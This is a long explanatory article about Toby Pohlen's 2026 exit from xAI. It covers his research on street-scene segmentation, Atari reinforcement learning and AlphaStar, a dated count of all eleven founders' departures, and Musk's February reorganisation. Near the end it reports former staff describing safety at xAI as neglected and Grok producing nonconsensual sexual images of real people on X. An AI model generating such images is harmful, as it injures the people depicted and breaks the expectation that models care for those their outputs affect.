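# Toby Pohlen's departure from xAI in February 2026 and the wave of exits around it

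## xAI and Toby Pohlen's part in building it

On 26 February 2026, the engineer Toby Pohlen announced on X that he had left xAI, the artificial intelligence company he had founded with Elon Musk and ten others three years earlier (Business Today, 2026). He had spent 16 days in charge of Macrohard, a project to build AI agents that could do the work of a whole software company. Fortune (2026) called Macrohard xAI's biggest AI bet.

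xAI builds large AI models, chiefly a family called Grok, and sells the use of them. Musk and Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, incorporated the company in Nevada in March 2023. Musk made it public on 12 July of that year, with a website, a list of staff and a mission to "understand the true nature of the universe", as Metz and McBride (2023), in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*, reported. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has owned xAI since 2 February 2026 and has renamed it twice, first to SpaceXAI and then to SpaceX Super Intelligence.

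Musk's reasons for starting xAI go back to OpenAI, which he helped create and whose board he left in 2018. The next year OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, in which Microsoft later invested about $13 billion, and Musk came to describe OpenAI as "effectively controlled by Microsoft". By the spring of 2023 he was talking about a "third option" besides OpenAI and Google, and about a "maximum truth-seeking AI", according to Engadget (2023). Beltran (2025) also describes xAI as Musk's alternative to OpenAI.

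The timing drew some criticism because in March 2023, the month xAI was incorporated, Musk had joined researchers and industry leaders in calling for a pause in training powerful AI models. Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and former OpenAI board member, said he looked "a little bit askance" at signing such a call while speeding up one's own effort. xAI did take on Dan Hendrycks as a safety adviser at the start. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a group that warns of existential dangers from fast AI development.

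xAI released its first product, the Grok chatbot, to paying subscribers of X in November 2023. Consumers still pay by subscription, and the most powerful version cost $300 a month when it launched in July 2025. Developers pay to use the models in their own programs through an application programming interface (API), which xAI opened in October 2024. xAI bought X in March 2025 and has since added tools for images, voice and coding. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) names ChatGPT as the rival to xAI's chatbots, and OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code as the rivals to its coding tools.

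### The eleven founders

In July 2023, xAI's website showed twelve men, including Musk, so some press reports count twelve founders and others eleven. Fortune (2023) and Benzinga reported where most of them had worked before.

| Founder | Came from | Known for, or led at xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Igor Babuschkin | DeepMind, OpenAI | AlphaStar; xAI's chief engineer |
| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto | The Adam training method; led research and safety |
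| Zihang Dai | Google | Transformer-XL, a design for language models |
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI | Oversaw infrastructure |
| Manuel Kroiss | Google, DeepMind | AlphaStar |
| Ross Nordeen | Tesla | Technical operations |
| Toby Pohlen | Google DeepMind | Atari and AlphaStar research; London team |
| Christian Szegedy | Google, for nearly 13 years | Batch normalization, a technique that steadies training |
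| Yuhuai (Tony) Wu | Google | Led the reasoning team |
| Greg Yang | Microsoft Research | Tensor Programs, a theory of neural networks |
| Guodong Zhang | University of Toronto | Led the image and video team |

Six of the eleven had worked at Google or its London AI laboratory, DeepMind, where Ba and Zhang had been interns. Ba was probably the best known. Metz and McBride reported that his 2014 paper with Diederik Kingma on Adam was the most-cited paper in artificial intelligence, with 95,460 citations. Pohlen had no result as famous. His record was that of a research engineer, who invents methods and also builds the large systems that run them.

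### Pohlen's research in Aachen and at DeepMind

Pohlen started in computer vision at RWTH Aachen University in western Germany. There he, Hermans and colleagues wrote *Full-Resolution Residual Networks for Semantic Segmentation in Street Scenes* (2016), about labelling every pixel of a street photograph as road, pedestrian, bicycle and so on. A self-driving car needs such a map of its surroundings. Neural networks of the time were better at recognising objects than at tracing their outlines. They shrank the image in steps so that later layers could take in a wide area and recognise a bus, for example, but each step discarded detail about exactly where the bus ended.

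The Aachen network runs two streams side by side. One keeps the full image size from beginning to end, while the other shrinks and then grows back. At each stage the network shrinks a copy of the full-size stream, joins it to the small stream and processes the two together. It then uses the result twice: as the next input of the small stream and, enlarged again, as a correction to the full-size stream. If z is the full-size stream, y the small one and n the number of the stage, then

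zₙ = zₙ₋₁ + H(yₙ₋₁, zₙ₋₁) and yₙ = G(yₙ₋₁, zₙ₋₁),

where H and G are functions that the network learns. The full-size stream only ever has something added to it. So part of the training signal can travel from the output back to the earliest layers without fading on the way, a property the group took over from an existing design, the residual network.

The group tested it on Cityscapes, a benchmark of 5,000 carefully annotated photographs from 50 cities. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over 19 kinds of object. The network reached 71.8%, matching the best published system, which had started from a network already trained on another task and used extra images. The Aachen group trained its network from scratch and used half-size images because full-size ones took too much memory. Its comparison with an ordinary residual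 network of nearly the same size is better evidence for the design itself. Trained in the same way on quarter-size images, the new network scored 65.7% and the ordinary one 62.8%.

Even at reduced size, the group had to split the computation into blocks and recompute intermediate results that would not fit in memory. Two of the standard components they used were batch normalization, which Szegedy developed with Sergey Ioffe, and Ba's Adam optimizer. Pohlen would later found a company with Szegedy and Ba.

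Pohlen then moved to DeepMind. Benzinga reported that he spent six years as a research engineer at Google. His main paper there as first author, *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018), concerns Atari video games, which researchers used to test reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards, which in a game are the points scored. By 2018 the best programs far outscored people on many Atari games but still failed badly on others. Pohlen and his colleagues wanted one program that could play nearly all of them at human level with the same settings.

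Their starting point was an established method in which a network estimates a value Q(x, a) for every game state x and action a: the total reward the player can expect from then on if it takes that action. Training pulls each estimate towards a target,

r + γ max Q(x′, a′),

which is the reward r just received plus the best value the network sees in the next state x′. The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The team changed three things about this method.

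The first was to add human demonstrations. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, rewards can be several hundred steps apart, so a program that presses buttons at random hardly ever finds any. The team stored an expert player's recorded games in one memory, while 128 copies of the program played at the same time and stored their experience in another. Every training batch drew a quarter of its examples from the expert and three quarters from the program. The team also gave the network an incentive to choose the same actions as the expert, but only for the expert's best game. Removing this incentive made no significant difference. The demonstrations mainly showed the network where the rewards were.

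They also brought high scores into the training data from the very beginning, and high scores cause trouble of their own. Points differ enormously from game to game, and training can break down when the targets vary too much. Earlier researchers had dealt with this by clipping every reward to the range from −1 to 1, after which a program that plays bowling can no longer tell one pin from ten. Pohlen and colleagues left the rewards alone and compressed the value estimates, with the function

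h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z.

The target then becomes h(r + γ h⁻¹(max Q(x′, a′))). This undoes the compression of the next state's value, adds the reward in real points, and compresses the sum again. Compression shrinks large values the most but keeps their order. In a bowling game of a single throw, one pin becomes 0.42 and ten pins become 2.42, while a value of 10,000 becomes about 199.

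The team proved that the compression leaves the best strategy unchanged in games without any element of chance. The theory is much weaker for games that involve chance, where even their proof that training converges requires a discount factor below about 0.02. They used 0.999, so the evidence for the method in those games comes from the experiments.

That high discount factor was possible only because of the third change, which the team called the temporal consistency loss. Earlier Atari programs had used 0.99. At that setting, a reward 300 steps away keeps about 5% of its value; at 0.999 it keeps 74%, enough for an action early in *Montezuma's Revenge* to get credit for a key picked up much later. But with so little discounting, successive moments in a game have almost the same value, and they also look almost the same. When training raises the network's estimate for one moment, it tends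 to raise the estimate for the next. The training target is based on that next estimate, so the target moves away as the first estimate approaches it. The consistency loss penalizes any update that shifts the network's value for the next moment away from the value given by an earlier, saved copy of the network.

The team then took the parts out again, one at a time, on six games:

- Without the consistency loss the program learned faster at first. Then its performance collapsed, and often the run crashed with numerical errors.
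- Without the compression, training stayed stable but scores were significantly worse.
- Without demonstrations the program did very badly where rewards are rare. In games that random play can explore well, the expert's example was less useful and could even do harm.

The team also tried replacing the compression with PopArt, another method, which rescales the targets using running averages, and the results were much worse. They suspected the demonstrations were the cause, because these include highly rewarding moments from the first batches, and PopArt's averages, unlike a fixed function such as h, need time to adjust.

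With a somewhat larger network, the program beat the average human player on 40 of 42 games, while no earlier program in the comparison had done so on more than 32. It also beat the expert's best recorded game on 34, so it was doing much more than copying, and it was the first program of its kind to finish the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*. On *Pitfall!* it scored 3,997 points against 6,464 for an average person, although earlier programs had scored next to nothing. Its main limitation was that it needed expert demonstrations, which the team had for only 42 of the 57 games in the usual set. DeepMind overcame that limitation two years later with *Agent57* (2020), which outperformed the human benchmark on all 57.

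### AlphaStar and how xAI recruited

Pohlen also worked on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*, in which players run an economy and command hundreds of units in real time. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) described it as the first AI to reach the top league of a widely popular esport without any restrictions on the game. Here too, training began with human examples. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports that imitating recorded games alone put the program above 84% of ranked human players. Another 44 days of play against a league of rival programs, some included only to find its weaknesses, took it above 99.8%.

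The paper has 42 authors, four of whom later founded xAI: Babuschkin, Kroiss, Pohlen and Wu. Babuschkin is listed second, and he and Kroiss are among the equal main contributors. The note on contributions lists Pohlen among those who designed and built the system, but does not include Wu's initials.

More than a third of xAI's founders had been credited on one DeepMind project, AlphaStar, less than four years before the company existed. xAI probably hired through acquaintance, with Babuschkin, who became its chief engineer, as the likely link. This is an inference, because an author list does not show who recruited whom, and some of the project's 42 authors may hardly have met. The founders also had other ties, since Ba and Zhang came from the same university and Szegedy and Dai came from Google. xAI valued the AlphaStar connection as a credential. Its founding statement, *Understand the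 Universe* (2023), includes AlphaStar and GPT-4 in a short list of breakthroughs that team members had worked on or led.

### What Pohlen built at xAI

At xAI, Pohlen moved from research towards the systems that deliver a model to its users, though his most widely seen work is the company's logo. The Memphis Flyer reported that he designed it and had confirmed this on X. The company was small enough that an early engineer could end up doing almost anything. Ten months after the launch, DW's *AI Lexicon — X* (2024) still counted only 34 people besides Musk on the technical team.

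His larger contribution was the engineering team in London. xAI registered a British company in December 2024, with an address at X's office in Piccadilly. UKTN (2025) wrote that Pohlen "is thought to be leading the London team", and xAI's recruitment supports this. xAI's *Developer Experience* advertised a post for which candidates had a short technical screening, two coding interviews and a final half-hour with "founding engineer Toby Pohlen". The person hired had to attend late meetings at least once a week because the rest of the team was in Palo Alto, eight hours behind.

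The London engineers specialised in large, highly reliable distributed systems, meaning software that runs across many machines at once, and had "built large parts of the Grok production stack", according to another xAI advertisement, *Software Engineer (Backend & Data processing)*. They did not train models, and the stack is everything between a trained model and the person who uses it. The office grew to 96 employees, according to Built In London, a jobs site.

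Colleagues also credit Pohlen with the platform through which outside developers use Grok. The hiring fits that account, because "developer experience" means the web pages and tools that such a platform offers its customers, and Pohlen would have approved the person hired. It is harder to tell how much of the code he wrote himself, as he was running a team by then.

A single request shows why a company like xAI needs this work. A developer at another firm might write a program that sends Grok a customer's complaint to summarise. xAI's servers have to check that the sender has an account, find a machine with the model loaded and spare capacity, run the model, send back the answer and record how much computing it took, so that xAI can charge for it. They have to do this for a great many senders at once, and demand is unpredictable. Built In London's listing for an API engineer describes much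 the same duties: model serving, request routing and scaling.

A model brings in no money from developers until all of that works. It also has to keep working, because when Grok goes down, so do the products other firms have built on it, and those firms can often switch to a competitor's model with modest changes to their code. Every answer takes time on expensive chips, which cost almost as much idle as busy, so engineers group requests and run them together.

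The AlphaStar team had faced a version of this problem. They ran 16,000 matches at once for each program in training, and bundled the requests for the next move to keep their chips busy. Vinyals and colleagues do not record which parts of the system Pohlen built, but serving a chatbot to the public would have been a familiar task to anyone who had worked on it.

xAI has kept this work in London since he left. On its recruitment page there, under its newest name of SpaceXSI, it offers places in small teams that build the infrastructure behind Grok and all its other products. The pay gives some idea of what the work is worth to the company: in xAI's *Backend Engineer* (2026), an advertisement from two months after Pohlen's departure, the salary for an API engineer in London ran from £107,000 to £262,000 a year, with shares on top.

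## The announcement and the count of founders who had left

Pohlen posted his farewell on X at 5:07 p.m. California time on Thursday 26 February 2026. It was 1:07 a.m. on Friday in London, the location on his profile, which is why some reports date the post to the 27th. SuperX, a service that analyses X accounts, has a copy of the full text.

### The post and the replies

He opened with "Three years, thousands of PRs, and a million jokes." A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to shared code that other programmers review. He told the team that no one was better at working late into the night. He thanked Musk for taking him on board, and wrote that he had learnt more about execution, speed and "product perfectionism" than he could have imagined. He planned to sleep for more than eight hours and write down what he had learnt (he already had a list) before thinking about what to do next.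 He ended by asking Gork, a parody of Grok that answers people on X, for its opinion.

In the post, Pohlen gave no reason for leaving and named no next job. He also did not mention Macrohard, the project he had been running, or SpaceX, which had bought xAI 24 days earlier.

Musk replied in one line, thanking Pohlen for helping to bring xAI to where it was, according to РБК's *Седьмой за три года соучредитель xAI уволился после реорганизации*, a Russian report based on Bloomberg's. By 27 March the post had 1.19 million views and 340 replies. Colleagues credited Pohlen with the API, which he had called "a massive effort" to build in October 2024.

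Other founders who left that month were just as friendly in public. Tony Wu called the company a family, and Jimmy Ba promised to stay close as a friend of the team. The Memphis Flyer wrote that the departures seemed amicable, judging from the founders' posts. Such statements are weak evidence of how anyone felt, because people who leave a famous employer seldom complain in public, especially if they may still own shares in it.

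Pohlen's earlier posts contain no hint of a departure either. In January 2025 he wrote that he loved working at xAI and that it had "virtually no meetings" and no pointless internal politics. On 17 January 2026, less than six weeks before he left, he posted a photograph from the start of a "Grokathon" in London. But SuperX mostly shows his popular posts, so hints in less popular ones could be missing.

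### What Pohlen has done since

On Wednesday 4 March, six days after leaving, he posted the first item on his list, a lesson from his time at xAI, which Business Insider reported in *xAI founding member describes 'grind' to get first Grok model out* (2026).

The lesson was about the launch of Grok. At 1:30 a.m. on 3 November 2023, Musk texted the company's group chat that they would need to go "extremely hardcore" for 36 hours. xAI had only an unfinished user interface and a base model with a little fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a predictor of text into a usable assistant. The team split up the work, and by the following evening xAI had announced Grok. Pohlen called it one of the best examples of fast engineering he had ever seen.

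He concluded that companies should "grind with purpose". He argued that a small, skilled team can beat much larger rivals if both the goal and the means of reaching it are completely clear. He also warned against working late to be seen and confusing pain with progress.

That warning doesn't seem to be a complaint about xAI, even though its employees describe 36-hour shifts and there are jokes about them sleeping in tents at the office. Pohlen used xAI's own launch as his example of hard work done well, and he praised a hardcore engineering culture as one of the most effective ways to speed up real progress. His condition about a clear goal and clear means may refer to Macrohard, the project he had just left and which xAI reportedly paused soon afterwards, but that is a guess.

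On 27 March, Pohlen's X profile still began with the single word "Sleeping.", followed by his former jobs. Press coverage up to early December 2026 names no new employer or company for him. Three other founders launched a start-up called Epochal on 24 November. *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future* (Constantin, 2026) named Guodong Zhang, Zihang Dai and Manuel Kroiss, but not Pohlen. He may be working on something unannounced.

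### The eleven exits

Pohlen was the seventh of the eleven founders to leave, and the other four left within the next 29 days. Some of these dates are more certain than others.

Kyle Kosic, the first founder to leave, returned to OpenAI in April 2024. The news came out only on 28 June, when *One of the original employees at Elon Musk's xAI has left* (Mathews, 2024) reported the date on Kosic's LinkedIn profile. That delay probably explains why later lists put his exit in mid-2024. The timing was awkward for xAI, which was raising $6 billion that spring with investor slides that prominently featured Kosic as a founding member. He left about a month before xAI announced the deal.

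Nolan dates Wu's departure to Monday 9 February 2026, while Wayt, in *The Risk of the Muskiverse's Steady Turnover*, dates it to early Tuesday. Both could be right, because late Monday evening in California is early Tuesday morning in New York. Ba followed late on Tuesday.

Zhang announced his exit on Thursday 12 March, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). Dai seems to have left the same week. Fortune reported on Monday 16 March that two founders had left the week before, and Tech.az names Zhang and Dai as the two who left around then.

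Business Insider first reported the last two exits. VibeHub, relaying its reports, dates the news that Kroiss had been telling people he was leaving to Wednesday 25 March. Ross Nordeen left that Friday, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Asia Business Daily's *All 11 xAI Co-Founders Leave Company After Three Years* noted that the xAI badge had disappeared from Nordeen's X profile.

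| Left | Founder | Role at xAI | Reason given | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Kyle Kosic | Infrastructure | None; returned to OpenAI | Mathews |
| February 2025 | Christian Szegedy | Researcher | None reported | Nolan |
| August 2025 | Igor Babuschkin | Chief engineer | To start a venture capital firm | Nolan |
| January 2026 | Greg Yang | Researcher | Health | Nolan |
| 9 or 10 February 2026 | Tony Wu | Led the reasoning team | "Time for my next chapter" | Wayt |
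| 10 February 2026 | Jimmy Ba | Led research and safety | "Time to recalibrate my gradient on the big picture" | Wayt |
| 26 February 2026 | Toby Pohlen | Led Macrohard; earlier, the London engineers | None | SuperX |
| Week of 9 March 2026 | Zihang Dai | Researcher | None reported | Tech.az |
| 12 March 2026 | Guodong Zhang | Led image generation | None reported | Bloomberg |
| About 25 March 2026 | Manuel Kroiss | Led pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model | None reported | VibeHub |
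| 27 March 2026 | Ross Nordeen | Operations; reported directly to Musk | None reported | The Next Web |

In these accounts, only Babuschkin and Yang gave a concrete reason. Kosic's move to a rival suggests one, but neither he nor xAI commented. Wu and Ba wrote phrases that would suit almost any resignation, though Ba's was also a joke from his own field, where a gradient is the signal that a training method such as his Adam uses to determine which way to adjust a network. Pohlen's silence about his motives was therefore normal among xAI's founders and does not in itself indicate why he left.

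### Why the reports gave different numbers

РБК called Pohlen the seventh of 12 founders to leave. The Memphis Flyer also called him the seventh but gave no total, and Business Today wrote on 27 February that "roughly half" of the original group had gone. The counts differ mostly because outlets disagree on whether Musk is one of the founders and whether Yang had really left.

Including Musk makes the total 12, and leaving him out makes it 11.

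It is less clear whether Yang had left. He announced in January that he would step back from his role after a diagnosis of Lyme disease, according to RB.RU's *Сооснователь xAI Тоби Полен покинул компанию*. Tech.az reported that he stayed on as an unofficial adviser. This probably explains why counts differed after Wu and Ba left, two weeks before Pohlen's exit. The Decoder (2026) counted six of the twelve founders gone and named them all, including Yang. TechCentral.ie's *Void of tech talent at Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) counted five and did not name them all, but Yang is the most likely omission. A count that continued from five would make Pohlen the sixth founder to leave.

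On the evening of 26 February, then, there were four defensible answers:

| | Yang counted as gone | Yang counted as still there |
|---|---|---|
| Musk counted as a founder | 7 of 12 (58%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Musk not counted | 7 of 11 (64%) | 6 of 11 (55%) |

"Half" is exact only if the count includes Musk and treats Yang as still at xAI. Business Today did not count that way, because its article lists Yang among seven departed founders. The phrase was probably out of date, since much of the article's wording matches Nolan's report of 11 February, when six of the 12 founders had left.

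The table of exits supports a count of seven of 11 founders gone, leaving out Musk and including Yang among the departures. Musk is left out because he owned and ran the company, and the count concerns the people he recruited. If he were included, the share who had left could never have passed 92%, even after all the others had gone. Yang counts as having left because he had given up his post, and an unofficial adviser is not a member of staff. Fortune's later count of nine of 11 gone by 16 March and The Next Web's count of all 11 gone by 28 March are also possible only if he had left.

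The coverage also contains smaller errors. Fortune counted nine departures but mentioned only two in February, when there were three. RB.RU wrongly dated Babuschkin's and Szegedy's departures to 2024, which doesn't affect the total. Briefly's *And then there were none*, a summary of a press report, links a wave of departures since the SpaceX merger to eight founders leaving since January. Eight is correct for the period since January, but only seven left after the merger because Yang stepped back before it.

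### How fast the founders left

On 22 July 2024, Pohlen wrote on X that xAI had set out to gain an advantage in data, talent and computing power, and that as of that day it had all three. Ten of the eleven founders were still at the company then. Eight of them remained at the end of 2025, and none by the end of March 2026.

One way to measure the change is to divide the number of exits by founder-months, where one founder-month is one founder at the company for one month. This gives the average risk that a founder would leave in a given month, and accounts for there being fewer founders left after each exit.

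March 2023, when xAI came into being, to December 2025 is 34 months. Eight founders stayed for all of them. If a founder counts as present for the whole of the month in which he left, Kosic adds 14 months, Szegedy 24 and Babuschkin 30. With three exits, the rate is

3 ÷ (8 × 34 + 14 + 24 + 30) = 3 ÷ 340 ≈ 0.9% a month.

In the first three months of 2026, Yang was there for one month, Wu, Ba and Pohlen for two each, and Dai, Zhang, Kroiss and Nordeen for three each. All eight left, so the rate is

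8 ÷ (1 + 3 × 2 + 4 × 3) = 8 ÷ 19 ≈ 42% a month.

The exit rate in early 2026 was about 48 times the earlier rate. At the earlier rate, the expected number of exits among eight founders over three months was about 0.2.

The exact figures depend on a few choices, but the 2026 rate remains much higher than the early rate under all of them. Some founders may have joined after March 2023, but counting from July, when Musk presented the team, raises the early rate only to 1.0%. If Yang never left, the 2026 rate falls to 7 ÷ 21, or 33%. Counting days instead of whole months raises the 2026 rate above 50%. Splitting the periods at New Year could also exaggerate the contrast, because anyone choosing that date already knows when the exits came. But splitting them at the start of February, the month of the merger, makes the contrast even larger, with four exits in 348 founder-months (1.1%) before that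 date and seven in 11 (64%) after it.

Eleven people is a very small group, but chance is still very unlikely to explain the exits if the founders decided independently. At the old rate of 0.9% a month, a founder has a 2.6% chance of leaving within three months. The chance that all eight go is 0.026 to the power of eight, which is less than one in a trillion. The old rate is uncertain because it rests on three exits. By the usual 95% standard, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.6% a month. But even at 2.6% a month, each founder has a 7.5% chance of leaving within three months, and the chance of losing all eight is about one in a billion.

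Those odds are far too extreme, because the founders did not decide independently. They worked for the same man through the same upheaval, and each exit may have made the next one easier. Zhang, Dai and Kroiss left within about two weeks of one another and later started a company together, so they may well have made their plans together. But even if the eight exits were only three separate decisions, the chance of all three at the higher risk of 7.5% is about 0.04%, so something had changed at xAI by early 2026.

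The numbers cannot show why so many founders left. SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February and Musk reorganised it later that month, both amid the exits, and no similar group of founders went through only one of these events. Figures for the rest of the staff would help. Nolan counted at least six other researchers who left in the weeks before 11 February, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many researchers xAI employed. A high rate for the group also does not explain any one person's exit. Yang's illness falls in the same three months as the other departures, and it might have led him to leave whatever Musk did.

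## The February reorganisation and the reasons for the exits

Musk reorganised xAI between Jimmy Ba's exit and Toby Pohlen's. He presented the new structure at an all-staff meeting, most likely on the evening of Tuesday 10 February 2026. Business Insider, as extracted in Briefly's *Elon Musk holds xAI all-hands meeting after a wave of staff departures*, put the meeting on Tuesday night, but Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) put it on Wednesday. The News International's *Elon Musk’s xAI shake-up amid co-founders’ departure* noted that Musk posted the full 45-minute video on X on Wednesday, which probably explains the difference. Tuesday also fits press reports that Pohlen led Macrohard for 16 days, counting back from 26 February.

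### Four teams, three of them led by founders

The plan divided xAI by product. The Star's *Musk reorganizes xAI after SpaceX merger and ahead of blockbuster IPO* (2026) lists each team's leader and responsibilities. *Elon Musk restructures xAI's teams following co-founders' departure* (Arroyo, 2026) adds that Guodong Zhang was also to help with coding.

| Team | Leader | Remit | Founder's time in the post |
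|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Aman Madaan, at xAI since 2024 | The main model and voice | Not a founder |
| Coding | Manuel Kroiss | Coding models and machine learning infrastructure | About 43 days |
| Imagine | Guodong Zhang | Images and video | 30 days |
| Macrohard | Toby Pohlen | AI agents that do a company's work | 16 days |

Five of the eleven founders were still at xAI that evening. Under the announced plan, three of them would lead teams, but Zihang Dai and Ross Nordeen would not. The plan also had no team for reasoning, research or safety, the areas that Tony Wu and Ba had led until that week.

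Arroyo wrote that Musk restructured xAI after Wu and Ba left. In Musk's account, the new structure came first and required some people to leave. Both may be partly right. Musk could hardly have prepared a plan with four teams and four leaders in the hours after Ba's announcement. He had probably begun it while Wu and Ba were still there, and they may have seen that it had no place for them, though no report confirms this.

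Musk told staff at the meeting that velocity and acceleration were what mattered and that whoever moved fastest would lead. He singled out three of the four teams. He predicted that real-time video would take up most of the world's AI computing and expected xAI to lead there. He expected Grok Code, the company's programming model, to be "state of the art" within two to three months, in a market where OpenAI and Anthropic were both investing heavily. He called Macrohard "probably our most important" project because it should be able to emulate any company whose output is digital.

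Zhang's team already had results, at least by xAI's own figures, which put Imagine's output at 50 million videos a day. Kroiss had a deadline. Pohlen's goal was the most ambitious of the three, but the reports contain no date or result for it.

All three men had left by the end of March. Zhang's old team later lost most of its members. SpaceX's AI group, by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, laid off about 60 people who worked on Imagine, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

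Musk announced the reorganisation before Pohlen left, but some reports reverse the order. The News International's *Elon Musk’s xAI co-founder Toby Pohlen steps down after three years* says the announcement followed Pohlen's departure, although the same outlet had also covered the staff meeting. Bloomberg's report is time-stamped 10:33 p.m. UTC on 11 February, 15 days before Pohlen's farewell. The reversed order makes Musk's remark that the reorganisation had "required parting ways with some people" look like an explanation of Pohlen's exit. It can't be, because Musk had just put Pohlen in charge of a team when he wrote it.

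### What Musk said about the people who left

Oreskovic (2026) quoted Musk's post on 12 February, which said that he had made the change to "improve speed of execution" and that the structure of a company growing as fast as xAI had to evolve. In the video, he explained the job losses by saying that once a company reaches a certain scale, some of its staff turn out to be "better suited for the early stages" (The Deep Dive, *xAI Confirms Layoffs During Reorganization as Half of Founding Team Departs*). Business Insider reported that he thanked those who had left but told the meeting that xAI did not need them for its future. He did not directly address the exits of Wu and Ba.

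Musk had a reason to describe the departures as his own decision, because SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors worry less about dismissals than resignations. Employees have the opposite motive, since a resignation looks better than a dismissal. The Deep Dive counted at least 10 engineers who had announced their exits within a week, some of whom had left weeks earlier, and Musk named none of them. His post is fair evidence that xAI dismissed some people that month, but not that Wu or Ba were among them.

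Musk's remark about the early stages explains very few of the founders' exits. Kyle Kosic, Christian Szegedy and Igor Babuschkin had left months or years before the reorganisation, and Greg Yang was ill. At the same meeting Musk gave three of the remaining founders a team each, so he evidently thought they suited the next stage. He can therefore have meant only Wu and Ba, if he meant any founders. A month later he announced that he was rebuilding xAI from the foundations, which seems to require the kind of people he had described as no longer needed.

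### The pressure to catch up

Reporters with sources inside xAI heard a less orderly account. In the week of the meeting, Wayt reported in The Information that Musk was dissatisfied with Grok's progress. He wrote that when Musk focuses on a problem, people usually leave, either because he fires them or makes them miserable enough to quit. He expected more senior exits in the coming weeks, and the five remaining founders all left within the next 45 days. Wayt based his forecast on his own reporting about Grok as well as on Musk's reputation, though turnover at Musk's companies is fairly easy to predict.

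The Financial Times linked Ba's exit in particular to this pressure. According to RB.RU's summary, tension had grown in the technical team because Musk demanded quick improvements to the models so that xAI could compete better with OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan also mentioned reports of tension over the pace of development and the technical demands, as well as Musk's frustration that xAI's "companion" chatbots had not attracted the use he expected. But she called the exact reasons for the departures unclear. Ba's farewell was warm and contained no reported complaint, so the link between the pressure and his exit depends on the newspaper's reporting.

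Two former employees gave The Verge their own explanation, which Futurism's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness* and The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* also reported. One described xAI as "stuck in the catch-up phase". He said the team worked through new versions very fast but never made a leap beyond what OpenAI or Anthropic had already released. The other said that xAI made almost no risky bets and couldn't beat OpenAI by doing what OpenAI had done a year earlier. He said people survived at xAI by keeping quiet and doing what Musk wanted.

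Musk agreed with the former staff about the basic problem, acknowledging that Grok was behind its main competitors, The Next Web reported in March. He wanted people to move faster, but they thought they were already moving fast in the wrong direction. An owner and his disgruntled former staff have little reason to tell the same story, so their agreement makes this friction the best-supported explanation for the wave as a whole. It explains the timing less well, because xAI had been trying to catch up since it was founded, and for most of that time its founders rarely left.

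The same two people complained that xAI neglected safety. One called safety a "dead org". The other said that Musk was deliberately making the model "more unhinged" because he regarded safety measures as a kind of censorship. One of them also told The Verge that many colleagues had grown disillusioned with the focus on sexual content. By then Grok had flooded X with nonconsensual sexual images of real people, and governments around the world were looking into it. Among the founders' exits, the complaint about safety would most plausibly explain that of Ba, who had led safety as well as research, but neither he nor any other founder is reported to have given it as a reason. The Verge did not name its two sources, and nothing identifies either as a founder.

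### Upheaval, and the reviewers from SpaceX and Tesla

xAI's staff also had to work through one change after another. The company merged with X in March 2025, and within about a year it lost its general counsel, its chief financial officer and its head of product engineering. Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, left in July 2025 and still had no successor seven months later, Nolan reported. Then SpaceX bought the whole company, and eight days after that Musk reorganised it.

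In March, xAI began to cut up to 30% of its workforce and gave some people no notice, according to Arab 48's *اضطرابات داخل "إكس إيه آي" مع رحيل مؤسسين وتحديات إدارية* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Employees complained that the company had not paid them what it had promised for taking part in programmes to develop Grok. Some also doubted that Musk's experience with cars and rockets carried over to AI models. The cuts may help explain why Kroiss and Nordeen left late that month, but they came too late to explain Pohlen's exit unless he knew of them in advance.

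The clearest case of Musk pushing out a founder also came in March. The Financial Times reported on 13 March that Musk had sent managers from SpaceX and Tesla to examine the work of xAI's staff. Reuters' *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports* (2026) calls them "fixers". Il Sole 24 Ore's *Musk orders new cuts in xAI after coding failure* reports that they paid particular attention to the training data, whose quality seemed to be one cause of the delay in the coding tools. xAI then dismissed several employees whose work the managers had judged inadequate.

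The Daily Star's *Elon Musk fires more xAI co-founders*, citing the Financial Times's sources, reports that Musk blamed Zhang for the problems with the coding product and took away his main duties, and that Zhang then left. Zhang formally resigned, though by then he had lost most of his role. It is odd that Musk blamed him, because in February Musk had put Kroiss in charge of coding, with Zhang only helping, and had expected success to take two to three months. A month later Zhang had left and Kroiss remained. Either Musk had since made Zhang responsible, or the February plan had little to do with whom he held to account.

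For the other founders who left in 2026, the record is thinner:

- Yang stepped down because of illness, by his own account.
- Wu, Ba and Pohlen each announced their own exit. No report claims that Musk dismissed any of them, though his post about parting ways leaves the matter open for Wu and Ba.
- Dai may have been a dismissal. Reuters and The Daily Star both wrote of "co-founders", in the plural, whom Musk had pushed out, but Il Sole 24 Ore has Dai simply leaving, and none of the three describes what happened.
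- Kroiss told people that he was leaving, which suggests a resignation. There is no account of who made the decision in Nordeen's case.

### Fatigue, and Pohlen's defence of the pace

Illness explains only Yang's exit. According to a summary on the Chinese technology site DoNews, he said his symptoms appeared because he had been working so intensely.

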